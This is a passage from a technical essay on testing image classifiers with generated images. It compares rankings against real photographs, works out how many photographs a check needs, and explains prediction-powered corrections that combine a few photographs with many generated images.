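| ImageNet photographs | 59.78% | 24.78% | 10.40% |
| Generated images | 56.56% | 26.12% | 27.86% |

Training on generated images raised accuracy by 19.26 points on ImageNet-D but by only 4.61 on ObjectNet. Further training on ordinary photographs raised ObjectNet accuracy by 3.27 points, so only part of the 4.61-point gain is due to the generated images. Training on generated images beat training on photographs by 1.34 points on ObjectNet and 17.46 on ImageNet-D.

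Still, ImageNet-D ranks the three networks in the same order as ObjectNet, and ImageNet does not. This suggests that training on generated images taught the third network something useful about real objects in strange settings. The matching order is weak support for the test, though, because ImageNet-D would probably have favoured the third network anyway. That network's training images came from the same generator as the test images and presumably showed many of the same objects and conditions, so it could also learn how Stable Diffusion draws them.

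### Which conditions are worst?

A test might rank models well within every condition and still misidentify the condition that lowers accuracy most. Vendrow and colleagues examined 23 conditions with ImageNet\*, which uses a learned word for each class to keep its generated images close to ImageNet. For each condition, they plotted many classifiers' accuracy on images from the base prompt against their accuracy on images with the condition, fitted a straight line, and recorded its slope and the average drop in accuracy.

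The slope is the number of points a classifier gains under a condition for each point it gains without that condition. Conditions that changed the lighting had lower slopes than those that changed the background, and attributes of the object, such as "red", fell in between. "In the water" and "studio lighting" caused similar average drops, but the slope was higher for water. If that holds for photographs, a developer can expect classifiers that are better overall to also do better on objects in water, while studio lighting may need special attention.

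A low slope also makes drops misleading for ranking models. Suppose the slope is 0.5, and one classifier scores 70% with the base prompt and 60% with the condition, while another scores 80% and 65%. The second classifier has the larger drop, 15 points against 10, but it is still the better choice because it scores higher on both.

Both scores in each of these plots come from generated images, so the slopes describe how classifiers behave on ImageNet\*. Nobody seems to have measured these slopes on matched photographs. The studies of filters suggest that agreement between generated images and photographs would vary between conditions.

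The check by Wiles and colleagues allows a direct comparison for four pairs of labels (robin, chameleon, lighthouse and lighter), which have error rates on both generated images and photographs. Ranking the four by how much the condition increased the error gives nearly opposite orders for the two kinds of image, with a rank correlation of −0.8. Four conditions are very few, and three of the increases on photographs are too close together to rank reliably. But the robin clearly had the largest increase on photographs and ranked only third on generated images. A tester who used the generated images to choose one problem to fix would have chosen the lighter, which ranked first on them.

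### One driving scene, two pictures

Correlations can also be computed across images instead of models. This is a more demanding test, because it checks whether a model struggles with the same scenes in their real and generated versions. Rosenzweig, Brito and colleagues (2021), in *Validation of Simulation-Based Testing*, generated a twin for each of 500 Cityscapes photographs. They gave each photograph's label map, which marks every pixel as road, car, person and so on, to vid2vid, a program that turns label maps into realistic video. The photograph and its twin therefore have the same cars and people in the same places, but the generator supplies everything the map leaves out, such as colours and shadows. Vid2vid is a generative adversarial network, an older type of generator than a diffusion model.

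One segmentation network labelled both versions of every scene. Its scores on the photographs and on their generated twins had a correlation of 0.403, so the twins' scores explained about 16% of the variation in scores between photographs. The correlation varied widely by class. It was about 0.7 for cars and for people, which matter most for safety, but fairly low for the sky, even though the network labelled the sky well in both versions.

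A larger set of 15,000 frames gave 0.457. These frames had no human labels, so Rosenzweig and colleagues used the output of a more elaborate segmentation network as labels. That network had the same basic design as the one they were testing. When both networks made the same mistake on a photograph, the mistake counted as correct, so this figure may not reflect the hardest scenes.

The researchers also compared the errors themselves. They described each region that the network had marked with 35 measurements, such as its size and how uncertain the network was at its edges, and trained a program to separate regions in photographs from regions in twins using simple rules. The program did this easily, and did even better when given only the errors. In the set of 500 scenes, the rules mostly involved the edges of objects, which vid2vid may draw badly. So the network had trouble with some of the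 same scenes in both versions but made recognisably different mistakes. Accuracy scores alone would not have revealed this, because the rules worked about as well for classes with similar scores on both sets as for classes with different scores.

Rosenzweig and colleagues compared generated images with photographs of the same scenes to justify a second step, in which vid2vid generates images from a driving simulator's label maps of scenes that nobody has photographed. With an overall correlation of about 0.4, the comparison seems a reasonable basis for trusting the new images for cars and people, but a weak one for most other things.

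### Counting chess pieces

Recent evidence for vision-language models is mixed. Across the 22 models in *RealityBench*, rank correlations between synthetic pictures and photographs ranged from 0.63 to 0.79. *BYO-Eval* (2025) reports closer agreement on a simpler task, counting between one and eight chess pieces in synthetic images and in real reproductions of similar scenes. Most models' results on the two sets were highly correlated, and the paper concludes that synthetic tests are a strong proxy for real counting ability in structured visual tasks.

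That conclusion may be right, but the paper calculates the correlations across the numbers of pieces, and eight pieces are harder to count than one in any kind of picture. If accuracy falls as pieces are added in both the synthetic images and the photographs, the correlation will be high even if the model is much worse on one of them. A high correlation across models, calculated separately for each number of pieces, would be better evidence that the synthetic images can show which model counts best.

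### A classifier that passes one test and fails the other

All of these correlations describe only the models tested. Odunlami and colleagues proved in 2026 that no score on generated images can guarantee that such a correlation will extend to every model. Their classifier that was nearly always right on generated images and nearly always wrong on photographs is an example of an exception.

The argument depends on whether some rule can perfectly distinguish generated images from photographs. If one exists and there are only two possible labels, a flexible enough classifier can use it to label generated images correctly and photographs incorrectly. Testing on more generated images would not reveal this. Odunlami and colleagues trained a classifier on generated images with correct labels and photographs with inverted labels. If the two kinds of image had overlapped, the training set would have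 included near-identical pictures with opposite labels, and the classifier could not have learned both. Its success is therefore further evidence that a neural network can separate the two kinds of image almost completely.

They recover a guarantee by limiting how abruptly the classifier can change its mind. Let f(x) be the classifier's score for an image x, positive for one label and negative for the other, and let f\*(x) be the ideal score. Suppose the two scores can't change faster than L and L\* per unit of distance between images. If the classifier is right on a generated image x, it is then also right on every image within a distance of

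r(x) = min( |f(x)| / L, |f\*(x)| / L\* )

The extra error on photographs is at most the share of photographs that lie outside the guaranteed distance of every correctly classified generated image. This bound explains why a nearby generated image is better evidence than a distant one, but it is probably hard to use in practice, because a tester doesn't know f\* and the limit L for a large network may be so high that the guaranteed distance is tiny.

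A small experiment shows that ordinary training can also go wrong. Odunlami and colleagues trained networks on points from one disc and tested them on points from another, moving the training disc further away each time. In one direction, the error jumped almost at once from the lowest possible value to that of guessing. Near the jump, some runs still reached the lowest possible error and others did no better than guessing, although they differed only by chance.

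For the 90 ordinary networks from the same study, errors on generated images and on photographs agreed much better, most closely when the images came from Qwen-Image. The networks came from 14 design families, and many differed only in details such as the number of layers. Odunlami and colleagues attribute the agreement to neural networks tending to learn similar rules whatever the data. The spread from weak to strong networks probably also raised the agreement, as the fifth classifier did for test Y.

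The constructed classifier needed mislabeled photographs, which no developer would use on purpose. A milder version of the problem arises whenever a model is trained and tested on images from the same generator. The ResNet-18 that Zhang and colleagues trained on generated images gained about four times as much on their generated test as on ObjectNet. Test images from a different generator would allow a fairer comparison between such a model and one trained only on photographs, and real photographs would be fairer still.

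## How many photographs does it take to check a generated test?

Real photographs are the fairest check on a generated test, but how many a tester needs depends on the question. Five can sometimes disprove a claim of a very high failure rate, but measuring an ordinary drop in accuracy takes hundreds. Generated images can reduce the number of photographs needed, though usually by less than a tester would hope.

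### What a small sample can establish

Suppose a tester collects 30 photographs of an object in snow, as many as Wiles and colleagues had for each of their searches, and the classifier gets them all right. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of a perfect score on n photographs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that is still compatible with a perfect score, by the usual 5% standard, is the p that solves

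(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. With 30 photographs, the rule gives 10% (the exact answer is 9.5%), so the classifier could still fail on nearly one photograph in ten. To rule out a failure rate of 1%, the tester needs about 300 photographs with no errors.

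A small sample is more useful for showing that a generated failure rate is too high when that rate is very high. If a classifier failed on 75% of real plates in snow, it would get five photographs in a row right only about one time in a thousand. Five correct answers would therefore be strong evidence that a generated rate of 75% is too high. If the generated rate is 10%, five correct answers are the most likely result even if that rate is accurate, so they show almost nothing.

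Measuring a drop in accuracy takes far more photographs. Suppose the classifier fails on 10% of photographs in normal surroundings and 20% of those in snow, and the tester takes n photographs of each kind. Each photograph counts as 1 if the classifier fails and 0 if it doesn't, so a failure rate of p gives a variance of p(1 − p), or 0.09 in normal surroundings and 0.16 in snow. The standard error of the measured drop is then √(0.25/n), or 0.5/√n.

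For the drop to be significant at the 5% level, the measured value has to be at least 1.96 standard errors above zero. Measured values scatter around the true drop, and about 80% of them are higher than a point 0.84 standard errors below it. A tester who wants an 80% chance of a significant result (80% power) therefore needs a true drop of 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 standard errors:

0.10 = 2.8 × 0.5/√n, so √n = 14 and n = 196

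That is about 200 photographs per condition, or 400 in all. The same calculation gives these numbers for other drops from a 10% baseline:

| Failure rate in snow | Photographs needed per condition |
|---|---|
| 15% | about 680 |
| 20% | about 200 |
| 30% | about 60 |
| 40% | about 30 |

A check with 30 photographs per condition can therefore reliably detect a rise from 10% to 40%, but not a much smaller one. This calculation is rough for samples this small, and a strict test would need somewhat more photographs. *GenSyn10* has 112 combinations of scene and lighting, so detecting a rise from 10% to 20% in each would take about 22,000 photographs per object. If every combination were tested at the 5% level, five or six would look significant even if none had a real effect.

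Photographing the same objects in normal surroundings and in snow helps, because some objects are hard in any surroundings. If failures on the same object in the two conditions have a correlation of 0.5, the variance of the drop falls from 0.25 to 0.13 per object. The tester then needs about 100 objects, each photographed twice, which is half as many photographs as with different objects in each condition.

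### Correcting the generated failure rate

Suppose the tester can get only 100 photographs of the object in snow but can generate 10,000 images. Pooling them would be a mistake, because the generated images would outnumber the photographs a hundred to one. In experiments that included images from the FLUX generator, *General Synthetic-Powered Inference* (2025) found that pooling real and synthetic data gave results close to those from synthetic data alone, with no guarantee on the error rate.

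Each class probably needs its own photographs, because the errors from relying on synthetic images can be large and can differ between classes. *Synthetic-Powered Predictive Inference* (2025) studied methods that return a set of possible labels, which should contain the right one a fixed share of the time. When the researchers used only synthetic images to decide how large the sets should be, the sets contained the right label for 0.1% of admiral butterflies and 99.9% of barracoutas. With only real images, the figures were 93.6% and 95.3%. A correction measured on barracoutas would therefore be useless for butterflies.

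The tester can instead use the photographs to measure how far off the generated images are. Each photograph gets a generated twin, and the tester also generates N more images in the same way. Let ȳ be the failure rate on the n photographs, f̄ₙ the rate on their twins and f̄_N the rate on the extra images. The corrected estimate of the real failure rate is

P̂ = ȳ + λ · (f̄_N − f̄ₙ)

where λ is a weight. With λ = 1, this is the generated rate f̄_N plus the difference between photographs and twins, ȳ − f̄ₙ. With λ = 0, the tester ignores the generated images.

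Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed the version with λ = 1 as part of a general method for combining a few trusted measurements with many predictions from a machine-learning model. They note that survey statisticians had long used the same estimate for averages. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, added the weight, because the original version can be less precise than the trusted measurements alone when the predictions are poor. The best weight for an average is

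λ = Cov(y, f) / [(1 + n/N) · Var(f)]

where y and f are the results on a photograph and on its twin.

The generated images can be much too easy or much too hard without biasing the estimate. If the twins and the extra images come from the same process, they fail at the same rate on average, so the term in brackets averages zero whatever the weight. *Revisiting inference after prediction* (2023), a separate analysis, confirmed that the original method's intervals contain the true value as often as they should, while an earlier method's intervals did not.

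In an invented example, the 100 photographs and their twins give these results:

| | Twin right | Twin wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph right | 78 | 2 |
| Photograph wrong | 12 | 8 |

The classifier fails on 20 photographs and 10 twins. The covariance is 0.08 − 0.20 × 0.10 = 0.06 and the variance of the twins' results is 0.10 × 0.90 = 0.09, which gives a correlation of 0.5 and, with 10,000 extra images, a weight of about 0.66. If the classifier fails on 13% of the extra images, the estimate is

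20% + 0.66 × (13% − 10%) = 22%

The correction raises the failure rate measured on the 100 photographed scenes, moving the estimate further from the generated rate of 13%. It does so because the 100 twins were easier than the extra images, which suggests that the photographed scenes were also slightly easier than usual.

### How much the correction saves

With a very large number of extra images, the variance of the estimate is Var(y − λf)/n, or

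[Var(y) − 2λ · Cov(y, f) + λ² · Var(f)] / n

The variance is smallest when λ = Cov(y, f)/Var(f), where it equals (1 − ρ²) · Var(y)/n and ρ is the correlation between failures on photographs and on twins. In the example, the standard error with the photographs alone is √(0.16/100), or 4.0 points. The correction multiplies the variance by 0.75, which reduces the standard error to about 3.5 points. Without the correction, the tester would need 133 photographs for the same precision. The table shows the effect of other correlations.

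| Correlation | Standard error with 100 photographs | Photographs that now do the work of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0 points | 100 |
| 0.3 | 3.8 points | 91 |
| 0.5 | 3.5 points | 75 |
| 0.7 | 2.9 points | 51 |
| 0.9 | 1.7 points | 19 |

Applied to both conditions, a correlation of 0.5 would cut the 200 photographs needed to tell 10% from 20% to about 150.

Generating more images soon stops reducing the number of photographs needed. *Sim2Val* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) applies the same kind of correction to robots and self-driving cars. It pairs n real runs with simulated ones and shows that N extra simulated runs multiply the variance by 1 − ρ² · N/(N + n), where ρ is the correlation between real and simulated results. At a correlation of 0.5, this formula gives 77 photographs with 1,000 generated images and 76 with 10,000, and no number of images brings it below 75. *Betting for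 Sim-to-Real Performance Evaluation* (2026) describes the same problem with robot simulators, where simulated data are easy to add but the estimates don't improve in proportion.

The driving scenes that Rosenzweig and colleagues paired suggest what correlations are realistic. Their overall correlations of 0.40 and 0.46 would reduce the number of photographs needed by 16% and 21%, and the 0.7 for cars and people would reduce it by about half. But these correlations are for segmentation scores and images from an older type of generator, so they could be quite different for a classifier and diffusion images.

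Generated images that are too easy also limit the correlation. In Wiles and colleagues' test, the classifier failed on 18% of real crayfish and 0.93% of generated ones, so most real failures had no matching generated failure. Even if every generated failure corresponded to a real one, the correlation could not exceed 0.21, and the correction would reduce the number of photographs needed by about 4%.

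A finer score than right or wrong can help, since the formula works for any number that the tester calculates the same way for every generated image. One option is the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label. Another is the share of errors the classifier makes on 20 twins of each photograph, generated from different starting noise. Luo and colleagues train a small model to predict the real result from the simulated one and features of the scene. This can raise the correlation, but the tester can't use any pairs from the training in the estimate.

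### What the correction has saved in practice

Nobody seems to have measured the saving for diffusion images paired with matched photographs. *Using Synthetic Data to estimate the True Error* (2025) studies the closely related problem of estimating one fixed model's error from a small real test set and synthetic data. The clearest measurements of savings come from studies of robots and of unlabelled photographs.

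In *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) tested programs that control a robot arm picking up objects. They collected about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items, and made a 3D model of each from a single photograph. They ran each program on the real arm and in simulation, gave partial credit for a successful grasp, and averaged the simulated score over many slightly different starting positions. Then they took 60 paired results at a time, added hundreds or thousands of simulated ones, and calculated how many real trials the correction had saved.

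| Program tested | Correlation | Largest saving in theory | Measured saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on one task | 0.72 | 52% | over 25% |
| General-purpose, four starting positions | 0.59 | 35% | over 20% |
| General-purpose, three starting positions | −0.05 | almost 0% | none |

The measured savings are well below the theoretical limit, probably because Badithela and colleagues did not tune the weight and used conservative intervals that remain valid for small samples.

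The last two rows describe the same program, robot and simulator, and differ only in that one leaves out the hardest starting position. Without that position, the correlation disappeared. The simulator's results separated the hard position from the easy ones, but not the easy ones from each other. A generated test might similarly correlate well with photographs across a mix of clear and blizzard scenes but not at all within light snow, so a tester can't assume that a saving measured on one set of conditions will hold for another.

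In *AutoEval Done Right*, Boyeau, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2024) applied the correction to ordinary ImageNet photographs. Their "synthetic data" are labels or scores that an AI model gives to real inputs, not generated images. They estimated the accuracy of five ResNets from a small number of labelled photographs and each network's confidence in its answers on the rest. The correction increased the effective number of labelled photographs by about 50%, so 67 would give about the same precision as 100 without it. This corresponds to a correlation of about 0.58. On comparisons of chatbots, with an AI judge in place of people, the gain was 20 to 25%. A tester who already has unlabelled photographs of a condition should probably try this before generating images.

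In large samples, the weight protects the tester from poor predictions by falling to zero when they carry no information, but its estimate is uncertain when there are few photographs. *No Free Lunch* (2025) shows that, for results that follow a bell curve, the correction helps only above a minimum sample size, and is always worse than using the real data alone when the predictions and real results are uncorrelated. *Adaptive Prediction-Powered AutoEval with Reliability and Efficiency Guarantees* (2025) proposes a method that returns to conventional testing when the automatic evaluations are too inaccurate.

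*Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) shows how to calculate the sample size in advance from the expected correlation. A pilot study could give only a rough estimate of that correlation. If 30 pairs give a correlation of 0.5, the true value could be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.7, which would reduce the number of photographs needed by between 3 and 53%.

### Where the extra images have to come from

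The correction removes the bias only if the extra images come from the same process as the paired ones. Boyeau and colleagues warn that their method loses its guarantees if the labelled and unlabelled data come from different populations. This can easily happen with generated tests, for example if a tester makes the twins from detailed captions of photographs but the extra images from a short prompt such as "a photo of a plate in the snow". The extra images will then probably be easier than the twins.

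Suppose that in the earlier example the true failure rate is 20% on photographs and 10% on twins, but 3% on extra images from a short prompt. With the same weight, the estimate would average 20% + 0.66 × (3% − 10%), or about 15%. The calculated standard error would still be about 3.5 points, and generating another million images would not reveal the mistake.

The safest method is to choose the scenes first. A tester could write 2,000 descriptions of plates in snow, covering different plates, places, lighting and camera angles, then generate images for all 2,000 and photograph 100 chosen at random. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) uses this design for robots, running real trials on a random subset of the sampled scenes, and its estimate is unbiased however poor the simulator is. However, the estimate is an average over the tester's list, which may not match the snow scenes the classifier will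 meet.

Badithela and colleagues could follow the rule only approximately. Their extra simulated objects came from an existing collection of 3D models, because no large set of real objects with matching models was available. They removed models whose category or shape had no counterpart among the real objects. This makes the two sets more alike, but it doesn't make them a random sample from one population.

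Filters can cause the same problem. If the tester uses CLIP to remove poor pictures from the extra images but keeps every twin, the two sets no longer come from the same process. Also removing the photographs whose twins fail the filter would limit the estimate to scenes that the generator draws well. The tester can keep every scene and give each rejected picture in both sets the same fixed score. The rejected pictures then lower the correlation but don't bias the estimate.

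### When there are almost no photographs

Sometimes photographs of a condition exist but nobody has labelled them. In *Predicting with Confidence on Unseen Distributions*, Guillory, Shankar and colleagues (2021) tried to predict a classifier's accuracy on such images. They measured how far each new set of images was from ImageNet, using measures such as the Fréchet distance that underlies FID, and used artificial corruptions to learn how distance relates to lost accuracy. The predictions failed on sets that differed from ImageNet because of how people had collected the images. A simpler measure, the drop in the classifier's average confidence from the ImageNet images to the new ones, worked much better and cut the prediction error by nearly half on these sets. Several makers of generated tests use FID to show that their images are realistic, but in this study it was a poor guide to how much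 accuracy a classifier loses.

A tester with no photographs can repeat the test with a second generator. If the failure rates on the two generators' images differ by 10 points, at least one is off by 5 points or more from the rate on photographs. Similar rates are some evidence that both are accurate, but the generators may make the same mistake, such as drawing every plate empty.

Staged photographs avoid the generator. A tester can put real plates in real snow, or use artificial snow in summer, although artificial snow may cause errors of its own. Staged scenes also tend to be tidy and to reuse a few objects. If a tester takes ten photographs of each of ten plates, and failures on the same plate have a correlation of 0.5, the 100 photographs give only about as much information as 18 photographs of different plates. Photographing many plates once or twice each is better. The tester also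 needs photographs of the same plates without snow for comparison, since most of the classifiers that Kotseruba and Tsotsos tested lost accuracy even on objects laid out on a plain grey cloth.

Web searches give more varied objects, but people chose which pictures to take and post, and a search engine matched them to the words. Both steps favour obvious examples, which could make the condition look more harmful than usual or the object easier to recognise. A search that ranks images with CLIP will also tend to return pictures that CLIP classifies correctly, so they are a poor test of CLIP. Some results may be generated, so the tester has to check where each picture came from. If only six usable photographs remain and the classifier gets them all right, its failure rate could still be as high as 39%.
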